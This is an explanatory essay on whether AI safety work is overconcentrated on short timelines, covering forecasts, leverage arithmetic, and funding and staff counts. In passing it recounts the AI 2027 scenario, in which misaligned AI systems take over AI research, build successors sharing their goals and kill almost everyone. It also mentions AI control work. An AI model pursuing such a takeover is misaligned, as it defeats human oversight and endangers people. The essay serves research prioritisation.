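# Whether the AI Safety Field Is Overconcentrated on Short-Timeline Worlds

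## What the dispute is about and how it could be settled

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, especially by escaping human control. People in the field have to choose projects without knowing when AI powerful enough to do that will exist. A project that needs eight years may finish too late if dangerous systems arrive in two, while one built around today's leading AI companies may fail if the systems arrive in fifteen years and somebody else builds them. Some people in AI safety argue that the field has planned too much for arrival within a few years and too little for arrival a decade or more from now. Others answer that work aimed at early arrival achieves more, and that the present balance may be about right.

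Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, makes the most careful published version of the complaint in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little to prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI, while professionals who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against it and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. Ord favours hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant, because the world would then be least prepared. He worries that the field's effort may be so lopsided that it neglects good opportunities at later dates, but he does not claim to know this: "I'm not sure, as it is hard to know the full portfolio of work."

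Ord had been blunter two months earlier, when Tremlett (2026), in *Propose a debate topic*, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to suggest a motion for a week of debate. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many work on AI risk.) Ord proposed that effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines, and he called their stance "more of a full-on bet" than a hedge. Edo Arad asked him to leave the community out of the motion and ask about the next $100,000 invested in AI safety. Ord declined because he thought that most citizens and politicians do not make this mistake, and that the claim can be true or false only of a particular group's portfolio. Dylan Richardson thought the movement's median forecast was about right. Ord replied that even if it was, the field did too little for the half of cases that fall after the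 median. So someone can accept the field's forecasts and still think it has misplaced its effort.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad timelines* also disputed Ord's description of the field. The commenter argued that much of the research on problems other than alignment (the task of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) tacitly assumes that advanced AI will arrive late. The commenter also thought too few people work on slowing AI down, and concluded that the field hedges poorly even against early arrival.

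### The terms

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Readers objected that these events could lie years apart and that each is vague. Ord conceded both points but kept the definition because he wants to forecast the deadline by which work on AI risk must have had its effect. If he used a more precise milestone, such as AI able to replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how that milestone relates to the deadline. His answer would also depend on the hardest one per cent of jobs to replace, some of which might stay with humans for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the danger.

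For several other writers, the milestone is the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), use a level they call Exceptional AGI, at which they expect many of the most severe risks to emerge. Two people who name different years may therefore agree with each other, because the years may refer to different milestones.

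A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they give to different arrival dates. A forecaster might give transformative AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, a 40 per cent chance of arriving from 2029 to 2036, and a 40 per cent chance of arriving later or never. The median of that forecast, the date with half the probability on either side, falls around the end of 2034. People can easily plan for 2034 and forget the other dates. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, complained of this in April 2025 in *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to*. She had seen people treat the median as a deadline, drop projects that might peak in 2029, and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse.

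The forecaster's three periods correspond to three kinds of world:

- In short-timeline worlds transformative AI arrives before 2029, a little over two years from October 2026.
- In medium-timeline worlds it arrives from 2029 to 2036.
- In long-timeline worlds it arrives after 2036.

These boundaries are a convention, and authors draw them in different places. The DeepMind researchers count anything before the end of the decade as short.

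Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), describe what the world might look like if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, most industries outside software have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. In the 2035 case, China has a substantial chance of leading, and AI at today's level or above has had a decade to spread through the economy. In the 2045 case, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the safety community has had twenty more years to save money and develop a strategy.

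### Fast work and slow work

The date matters to a funder because some kinds of work take longer than others to have an effect. Safety policy inside an AI company can matter almost at once, as Oscar Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on*, because the people who write it already work alongside the people who build the systems. A student who starts a doctorate this autumn and takes five years over it will finish in 2031, too late for the degree to be of use in a short-timeline world. A new research field takes even longer to develop. Ord recalls that ten years ago Allan Dafoe had to explain to him what "AI governance" meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

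Taylor and MacAskill expect a community of safety researchers in China to take many years to build. They also think it would be more valuable if advanced AI arrives late, because China would then be more likely to be building the decisive systems, and its attitude to safety would be more likely to matter. They class outreach to school pupils and support for junior politicians who may later hold senior office as slow work too. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are better suited to short timelines.

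Some work does not fit neatly into either the short-timeline or the long-timeline category. Delaney thinks policy work aimed at the US government is useful on nearly every timeline. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) plans for both early and late arrival within one research programme. It proposes building a guardrail in the short term, a system that estimates how likely a harmful outcome is if an AI carries out a user's request, and over a longer period a different kind of AI with much stronger safety guarantees. The aim, which the paper calls "anytime preparedness", is to have the best results so far ready for use whenever the danger comes.

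### What "overconcentrated" means

Leverage is how much good a given amount of effort does if a particular arrival date turns out to be correct, regardless of how likely that date is. Marginal value is the good that one more person or grant would do, given the work already under way. Funders act on marginal value, which can be low even where leverage is high if enough people are already preparing for that date.

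To call a field overconcentrated is to compare two sets of shares: the effort that it devotes to each arrival date and the effort that it ought to devote. A count of the first set alone settles nothing. An invented example shows why. Take the forecaster above, with probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent. Suppose that each doubling of the effort aimed at a given kind of world adds a fixed amount of good if that world comes about, and that this amount is six times as large in short-timeline worlds as in the other two. If *s*, *m* and *l* are the shares of effort aimed at short-, medium- and long-timeline worlds, the expected good varies with

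0.2 × 6 × log *s* + 0.4 × 1 × log *m* + 0.4 × 1 × log *l*

and it is greatest when the shares stand in proportion to probability times leverage. That means 1.2 to 0.4 to 0.4, or 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The marginal value of work on each kind of world is its probability times its leverage, divided by the share of effort that it already receives. Here are three ways in which a field might spread its effort, with the marginal value (in arbitrary units) that results:

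| Shares of effort: short, medium, long | One more grant for short | One more grant for medium | One more grant for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 1.3 | 8 | 8 |

If a field considers short-timeline worlds 20 per cent likely and gives them 20 per cent of its effort, that effort is badly misallocated, because its next grant would do six times as much good there as anywhere else. If it gives them 60 per cent, no reallocation would do more good, even though most of its effort goes to worlds it considers unlikely. At 90 per cent it gives them too much, and a grant for later arrival would do six times as much good as one for early arrival.

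The result depends heavily on the leverage figure of six. If leverage were the same in all three kinds of world, the best share for short-timeline worlds would fall to 20 per cent, and a field that gave them 60 per cent would be giving them three times the best share. The best allocation also depends on the assumption about doublings. It is more lopsided if extra effort loses value more slowly than assumed, and more even if it loses value faster. The example also simplifies by assuming that each piece of work helps at only one date.

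The table also connects Arad's question to Ord's. If the next $100,000 would do more good spent on longer timelines than on short ones, the field is overconcentrated on short ones, and vice versa.

People in the dispute reason this way informally. One participant in the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* wished that effective altruism were large enough to hedge more, but thought that with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, it could reasonably stake its effort on a possibility this important that nobody else was working on effectively.

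### The dispute from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) ran an internal survey on a question close to that of leverage. Bengio and his co-authors in February 2025, and the DeepMind researchers that April, favoured preparing for early arrival while treating the date as uncertain. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very early arrival by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also appeared that April, as did Elmore's protest against planning around a median. Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, published the same month, defended slow research even for people who expect early arrival. Ord proposed his motion on 15 January 2026. On 22 January Taylor and MacAskill favoured earlier dates for some kinds of work and later dates for others. On 2 March Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice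 debate topic*, announced that the forum would debate a different subject, but Ord's essay still came out that month. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on the copy of *Broad Timelines* on the discussion site LessWrong and favoured early dates for most people. Delaney leaned the same way that spring. In June *Timelines to what?*, by Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving (tlevin, 2026), weighted probabilities by leverage and favoured early dates, but Levin said he was not sure that the field's present distribution was far off. In his latest statement, an interview released by Wiblin (2026) on 6 August as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues for a mixed portfolio in which individuals specialise.

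### Steps towards an answer

Comparing the actual shares of effort with the best ones requires several inputs, and people have studied some far more than others. Delaney remarks that the likelihood of each date has received far more attention than where effort has more impact. Likelihood still has to come first, because impact at a date counts only in proportion to the chance of that date. It also matters what people in the field believed, since people who put most of their probability on 2027 would have made a different mistake from people who knew 2027 was unlikely and worked on it anyway.

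The next question is where money and people go. Ord is unsure of his own claim because he has no such count, and Delaney suggests that somebody should make one. Another question is leverage, which may differ between work to stop AI from taking control and work to improve a future in which humans keep control.

Timing and neglect can also change the result, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and on leverage. If work for later arrival dates can wait, the field may sensibly do the work for early dates first. How much it loses by doing so depends on transfer, which is how useful work designed for one arrival date remains if the actual date is different. People on both sides invoke neglect. Few people may be working on late arrival today, which would make the next person to work on it more valuable. But if arrival is late, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, which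 makes today's contribution a smaller part of the whole.

With those inputs, a funder can set a target share of effort for each kind of world and compare it with the current share. Ord's suspicion is right if the current share for short-timeline worlds exceeds the target by more than errors in the two estimates could explain.

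## How likely each arrival date is, and whether the field agreed on 2027

Anyone assigning probabilities to short-, medium- and long-timeline worlds needs to choose a milestone first. They can use forecasts of a different milestone only after estimating the time between the two.

### The choice of milestone

The earliest of the common milestones is Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both helped write *AI 2027*, now forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from their forecasting group, AI Futures Project, defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI could reach that point without being able to judge which experiments are worth running, so full automation of AI research may come later. A later milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all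 cognitive tasks, which the group calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Ord's transformative AI may come later still.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about the gap between the two milestones as well as the dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 for the Automated Coder and about a year later for top-expert AI. Lifland's medians were mid-2030 and roughly mid-2033. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thinks the gap could be longer still. When he adjusted the group's computer model that August, he gave equal weight to four options: capping the gap at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped.

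The story in *AI 2027* shows why the choice of milestone matters in practice. In Lifland's retelling on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence about a year later. In the darker of the story's two endings, they effectively run everything by 2030 and kill almost everyone that year. But humans lose their chance to prevent this much earlier, when misaligned AI systems take over the research and build successors that share the AI systems' goals. A funder of alignment research who used the visible catastrophe as the milestone would plan for a date more than two years too late. The automation of AI research is a safer milestone for that funder, while someone preparing governments for mass unemployment could reasonably use a later one.

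The answers of less specialised forecasters depend even more on definitions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another. Their answers also changed substantially depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year matching a given probability. Respondents with settled views would answer both questions consistently, so the survey is weak evidence about any particular decade.

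### Three numbers from one forecast

In his essay for Forethought, Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert AI, as of early 2026, to show how much a single year leaves out. The most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that this AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

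The three numbers differ because the forecast is lopsided. Top-expert AI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it could be delayed by decades, and those late dates make the median later than the mode. Kokotajlo could truthfully have said both that 2028 was the most likely year and that top-expert AI would probably not arrive by the end of 2028.

Ord also divided the forecast by American presidential term. Kokotajlo gave 28 per cent to the current term, 35 to the next, 13 to the one after that and 24 to everything later. The terms end in January 2029, 2033 and 2037, so they match the three kinds of world almost exactly, with 28 per cent for short timelines, 48 for medium and 24 for long. At the start of 2026, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines gave a 72 per cent chance to arrival in 2029 or later.

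Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, is wider and later. His median is 2038, his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he sees about a one in five chance that it arrives within the next five years. He thinks everyone's forecast should have roughly this shape, because well-informed people disagree and nobody is in a good position to say which of them has the best foresight. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging them would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

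Greenblatt is less willing to defer. In his comment on Ord's essay, he gave full automation of AI research about a 25 per cent chance within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five, or by about September 2028 and March 2031. He did not think other experts' views should move him much towards later dates. Deferring would widen his forecast and push the median back a little, he wrote, but would also raise his probability of very early arrival.

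Ord's and Greenblatt's forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. Spreading Greenblatt's first 25 per cent evenly over the two and a half years, and continuing at the same rate to the end of 2028, gives a short-timeline world a chance of about 28 per cent. If transformative AI came a year after the automation of AI research, that chance would fall to about 18 per cent. The remaining gap between that figure and Ord's 10 per cent is real disagreement.

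### Was there a consensus on 2027?

The year 2027 became prominent in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in the abstract for a talk that September, which is on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024) page. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people across most mental work.) He extrapolated from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, in which, he argued, language models had gone from roughly the ability of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student. He expected another jump of the same size because computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, and developers were turning chatbots into agents that can act by themselves. The milestone he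 had in mind for 2027, quoted in Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), was models able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 drew criticism within two months. Kannegieter (2024) discussed the obstacles to that date in *AI Timelines and National Security* and argued that Aschenbrenner had relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

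Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than Aschenbrenner. In January 2025 he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he was more cautious, saying it would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until at least January 2025. So for a couple of years, several prominent people treated 2027 as about the middle of the range or the most likely date.

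By the time *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its lead author's median forecast had already moved. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists the medians Kokotajlo and Lifland had held over the years for AGI (meaning top-expert AI). In April 2026 they moved their dates a year and a half earlier, and the row below for that month is calculated by subtracting that amount.

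| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft of *AI 2027* begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecasts published alongside the scenario also disagreed. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a joint median of 2033. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters also argued for later dates, partly because a forecast based on a model tends to miss whatever the model leaves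 out.

*AI 2027* is named for 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median in early 2024, when the first draft was written, and the story was meant to follow his view more than anyone else's. Lifland told AXRP that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Scott Alexander, who did much of the rewriting, gave the same reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and added that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean that events move more slowly in about four cases out of five. Some readers still thought the choice misleading. Lifland answered that it is fair to use the most likely year if it is not too far from the median and the authors are open about what they are doing.

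AI 2027 was open about the fact that 2027 was its most likely single year (the mode) rather than its median, though many readers missed the distinction. When Kokotajlo gave a later median in the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers compared it with the scenario's 2027 date and reported a long postponement. As AI Futures Project complained, this compared an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by two to three years, and his mode by about one. People who took 2027 as a promise will still hold the missed date against the field.

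The field had no consensus that transformative AI would arrive in 2027. The people who made that year famous had median estimates ranging from 2028 to 2033 when they published. AI Futures Project wrote that December that there was "nothing close to an expert consensus", and cited an average of prediction sites that gave even odds by 2030. Still, nearly everyone in this circle thought 2027 was plausible enough to plan for, including FutureSearch's relatively sceptical forecasters, who put the chance of a superhuman coder by then at about 10 per cent. All these figures come from people who forecast in public, and ordinary safety researchers may have expected something different in 2025.

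Most of the field's best-known forecasters did not say that arrival in 2027 was probable. If the field bet heavily on that year, it would have needed another reason, such as an argument about leverage.

### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures forecasts lengthened through 2025, then shortened again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed their forecasts mostly because of evidence about coding. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete by how long a skilled human would need to do them. Scores for new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, continued a fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from five and a half months to four, and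 Lifland cut his to four and a half. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the length of tasks he thought an Automated Coder would have to complete four times out of five, from three years to one.

That second change is a judgement about how hard the remaining problem is, and the two forecasters have always relied on such judgements. It also points to a weakness in the method. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace every engineer, and the forecast date depends on where the forecaster sets that threshold.

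In August 2026 AI Futures Project tried to reduce this dependence by adding two other ways of estimating the same date. One of them extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts uplift today at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, and the wait is

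5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

which ends in about May 2028.

The result is sensitive to the first of those inputs. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the other two inputs stay the same, an uplift of 4 today moves the arrival of the Automated Coder forward to autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 delays it until spring 2030.

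Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than three independent measurements would, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit that they may unconsciously have picked values that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland still adds time for undiscovered mistakes, and the 2025 model gives him some reason to. Its median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he went with 2030 and now thinks that was the better guess. The model also turned out to contain a programming error that had moved its median by about nine months.

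In August, Halstead published his own probabilities for the first time. The model's estimate was a 70 per cent chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90 per cent chance by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent.

The group's median timelines have shortened but have not converged. In the discussion of the same August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was now less than two and a half years away and that Lifland's median was no closer to Kokotajlo's than before. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and Kokotajlo said it was causing him angst.

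If the reader's figure is right, Kokotajlo's median falls no later than about February 2029, and the probability of a short-timeline world has grown within the year from the 28 per cent that Ord reported to nearly half. Some of that growth may come from a change in the question. Since August the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its earlier forecasts were ambiguous on this point, and its members had made different assumptions. A funder who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely should shift some of the group's early probability to later dates.

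Forecasters outside this circle still expect AGI much later. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments). The typical panellist saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

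In late July 2026, the question list on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The two dates are over four years apart, about the same gap as between a short-timeline and a medium-timeline plan.

The stricter definition explains some, but hardly all, of the twenty-year gap between the forecasts of the institute's experts and Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project thinks most experts have not given much thought to forecasting AGI. But people who already believe that AGI is coming soon are more likely to become forecasters. Lifland used to correct for this. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he assumed that people interested in AI safety leaned towards early dates. He moved his median to 2050 the next year, after AI systems improved much faster than he had expected on two standard tests,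 one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. Because he underestimated the pace of progress once, he has reason to trust early forecasts more, but the selection effect remains.

Even the late forecasts are early by older standards. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's remark that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant roughly ten to twenty years, which many people would now call long.

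### Probabilities for the three kinds of world

Only Kokotajlo's January figures come directly from a published breakdown. The others are interpolations that assume probability is spread evenly between the dates each forecaster gave. For Halstead, the calculation starts from zero in August 2026 and continues past 2035 at the rate of the preceding five years. The panel's row treats the panel as one person with a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (80 per cent of one half).

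| Forecaster | Milestone | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Top-expert AI | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Top-expert AI, with no deliberate slowdown | nearly 50%, from his median | not stated | not stated |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder, with no deliberate slowdown | about 40% | about 45% | about 15% |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | about 28% | at least 22% | at most 50% |
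| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | about 10% | about 35% | about 55% |
| Erdil, as Ord reports him | Full automation of remote work (median 2045) | not stated | not stated | more than 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, on the demanding definition | not stated | not stated | more than 60% |

The rows should not be averaged as they stand, because they forecast different milestones and two of them rule out a slowdown. A funder can choose one milestone and move the other forecasts earlier or later to match, as with Greenblatt's above. The adjusted forecasts still differ enough to change a budget. In the earlier invented example, where effort did six times as much good in short-timeline worlds, Ord's 10 per cent would justify giving those worlds 40 per cent of the field's effort, and a probability of 50 per cent would justify giving them 86 per cent.

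## Where the field's money and people go

A funder may think short-timeline worlds deserve 40 per cent of the field's effort, or 86 per cent, but neither figure is much use unless the funder knows the current share. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published the count of effort by timeline that Delaney called for in the spring.

Several people have mapped the field, but by subject rather than by timeline. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts technical projects by research agenda. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) follows 18 research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. Its author found that money and research attention rarely coincide, and that one tends to lag the other by years. Counting grants could therefore give a different answer from counting researchers, even if both counts were accurate.

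In November 2025 Coefficient Giving, the field's best-documented funder, advertised for a chief of staff in its division for global catastrophic risks, which covers AI and biosecurity. One example project in the advert, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* (2025), is a memo on how much of the division's work is a bet on short timelines, and what the division could do to move in either direction. The division's leaders probably didn't already know the answer, since they proposed this as a project. The memo, if anyone wrote it, does not seem to be public, so outsiders have only indirect evidence.

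### Money

Most of the public funding figures come from Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of this money comes from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, plus additional money from dozens of other donors it advises.

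The growth was sudden. As late as March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Estimates of the field's funding shares based on 2025 grants would describe a portfolio about a third of the present size.

The expansion is partly a bet on early arrival. The first reason Coefficient Giving gives for its urgency is that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they previously thought, potentially within a few years. The second is that it expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be ready to spend it well. They need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. That would be true even if transformative AI were fifteen years away, and Coefficient Giving is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare.

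Its AI teams have also changed how they find projects. They fund proposals people send in, renew and enlarge earlier grants, and create new organisations to fill gaps they have identified. In May 2026 they reported that, as their timelines shortened, they had moved effort towards creating organisations and closed an open call for proposals to free up staff. The gaps they wanted to fill included a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for verifying agreements on AI, and more specialised outside auditors. Coefficient Giving has since launched Project Tailwind, which looks for and funds potential founders of ambitious safety projects.

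Starting new organisations is a slow way to respond to urgency. In a letter in March, the chief executive wrote that they take far more labour per dollar at the start and bring larger benefits later, and hoped that some could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. An organisation that reaches full size in mid-2028 has a few months left to help in a short-timeline world. Coefficient Giving's belief in earlier dates has thus led it towards some projects that would do best if AI arrived in the 2030s.

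Claire Zabel launched Coefficient Giving's Short Timelines Special Projects team in 2025 to work out what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. That year, Coefficient Giving described the team's concern as AI arriving before most of the people involved have understood how fast it is advancing. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), a later Coefficient Giving advert, gives the fullest account of the team's work. The team is supposed to find every way money could make early arrival go better and ensure that somebody acts on it. It also takes on projects that the other teams do not cover well enough. It makes grants, but relies on them less than the other teams do. Its staff also research strategy, write proposals for new organisations, recruit founders, bring senior people together, and are open to investing in companies.

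The other AI teams divide their work by theme, and Coefficient Giving says they hedge across timelines. It also thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

Coefficient Giving has not said how much its short-timelines team spends, but the team probably spent little in 2025, since Zabel was still building it and choosing among possible projects in March 2026. The technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, and the AI governance and policy team gave over $140 million. Together, these two teams, both of which hedge, gave nearly $300 million. The short-timelines team may account for more in 2026, though its spending would understate its work because so much of that work is research and recruitment.

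Dollars may be the wrong unit for the other teams too. Coefficient Giving says that its biggest constraint is people rather than funding. Each of its grantmakers is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and only a few dozen people in the world make AI safety grants for a living. Renewing a large grant takes much less of their time per dollar than finding a founder for a new organisation. If Coefficient Giving spent most of its money on renewals and most of its staff's time on new organisations, the share of its money going to short-timeline work could be quite different from the share of its staff's time.

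Four other funders seem not to have published a time horizon comparable to Coefficient Giving's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large source of grants, recommended 89 organisations for funding in 2025, and a public breakdown sorts them by cause. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field in 2025 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found recent calls for technical research from the other three: the UK AI Security Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

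Dickens also thinks technical safety research gets considerably more money than policy work, though he made no serious attempt to measure either. The gap was small at Coefficient Giving in 2025, with $157 million for technical research and $140 million for policy. AI companies probably account for much of the difference he sees, since they pay for a good deal of safety research themselves. Totals based on grants leave out this spending.

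### People

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. These are rough estimates, and the later one rests on a list of organisations compiled that September. Adding up the list's entries by type of work, and merging the smaller types, gives the following:

| Type of work | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | about 120 |
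| Evaluations (testing what models can do and how dangerous they are) | about 100 |
| AI control (safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned) | about 10 |
| Mathematical theory of agents and alignment | about 10 |
| Other technical work | about 375 |
| Governance | about 220 |
| Non-technical research | about 160 |
| Advocacy | about 80 |
| Forecasting and other non-technical work | about 25 |

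Only a few of these types of work can be linked to a particular timeline. Evaluations and control mostly concern current or near-future AI systems, so the 110 or so people in those areas appear to be working on early arrival. Mathematical theory usually takes many years to produce anything a developer can use, and only about ten people work on it. On this evidence, roughly ten times as many people do work suited to early arrival as do work suited to late arrival, but the two groups together make up only a fifth of the technical staff. Interpretability could belong on either side, since a company might use today's methods to check a model next year, while a reliable way of reading a model's goals could take a decade to develop.

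The list has errors in both directions. It includes only 85 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Safety staff at these companies can often act sooner than anyone else, so leaving some of them out would make the field look less focused on early dates than it is. They are still a small part of each company's workforce. Arb Research estimated that the safety team made up under 5 per cent of all staff at one large AI company and smaller shares, down to under 1 per cent, at four others. Leaders of the company with the highest share gave mid-2027 as their date for full automation of AI research.

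The list also leaves out many academics and several Chinese research groups, whose work may have longer horizons. It counts one organisation twice. It gives a Berkeley centre 10 staff, though a researcher there counts 18, and a Cambridge centre 25, though someone there thinks only about a quarter of the centre's work is relevant. The figures are also dated. The list gives Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer, 10 people, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years.

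Training programmes suggest that the field is investing in longer timelines. Some 2,000 to 2,500 people are likely to finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed a year earlier. Several hundred more may finish fellowships in policy and governance. These programmes usually last months, and some fellows produce useful research during them. But most fellows are fairly junior and need supervision from experienced researchers, who are scarce. Employers therefore prefer people who can already work independently, and many fellows may take years to reach that point.

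The growth of MATS, one of the best-known programmes, shows how long such an investment can take to produce results. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to MATS, then a side project by some students connected with Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it had no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and more than 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder who had expected transformative AI by 2021 would probably have turned the students down.

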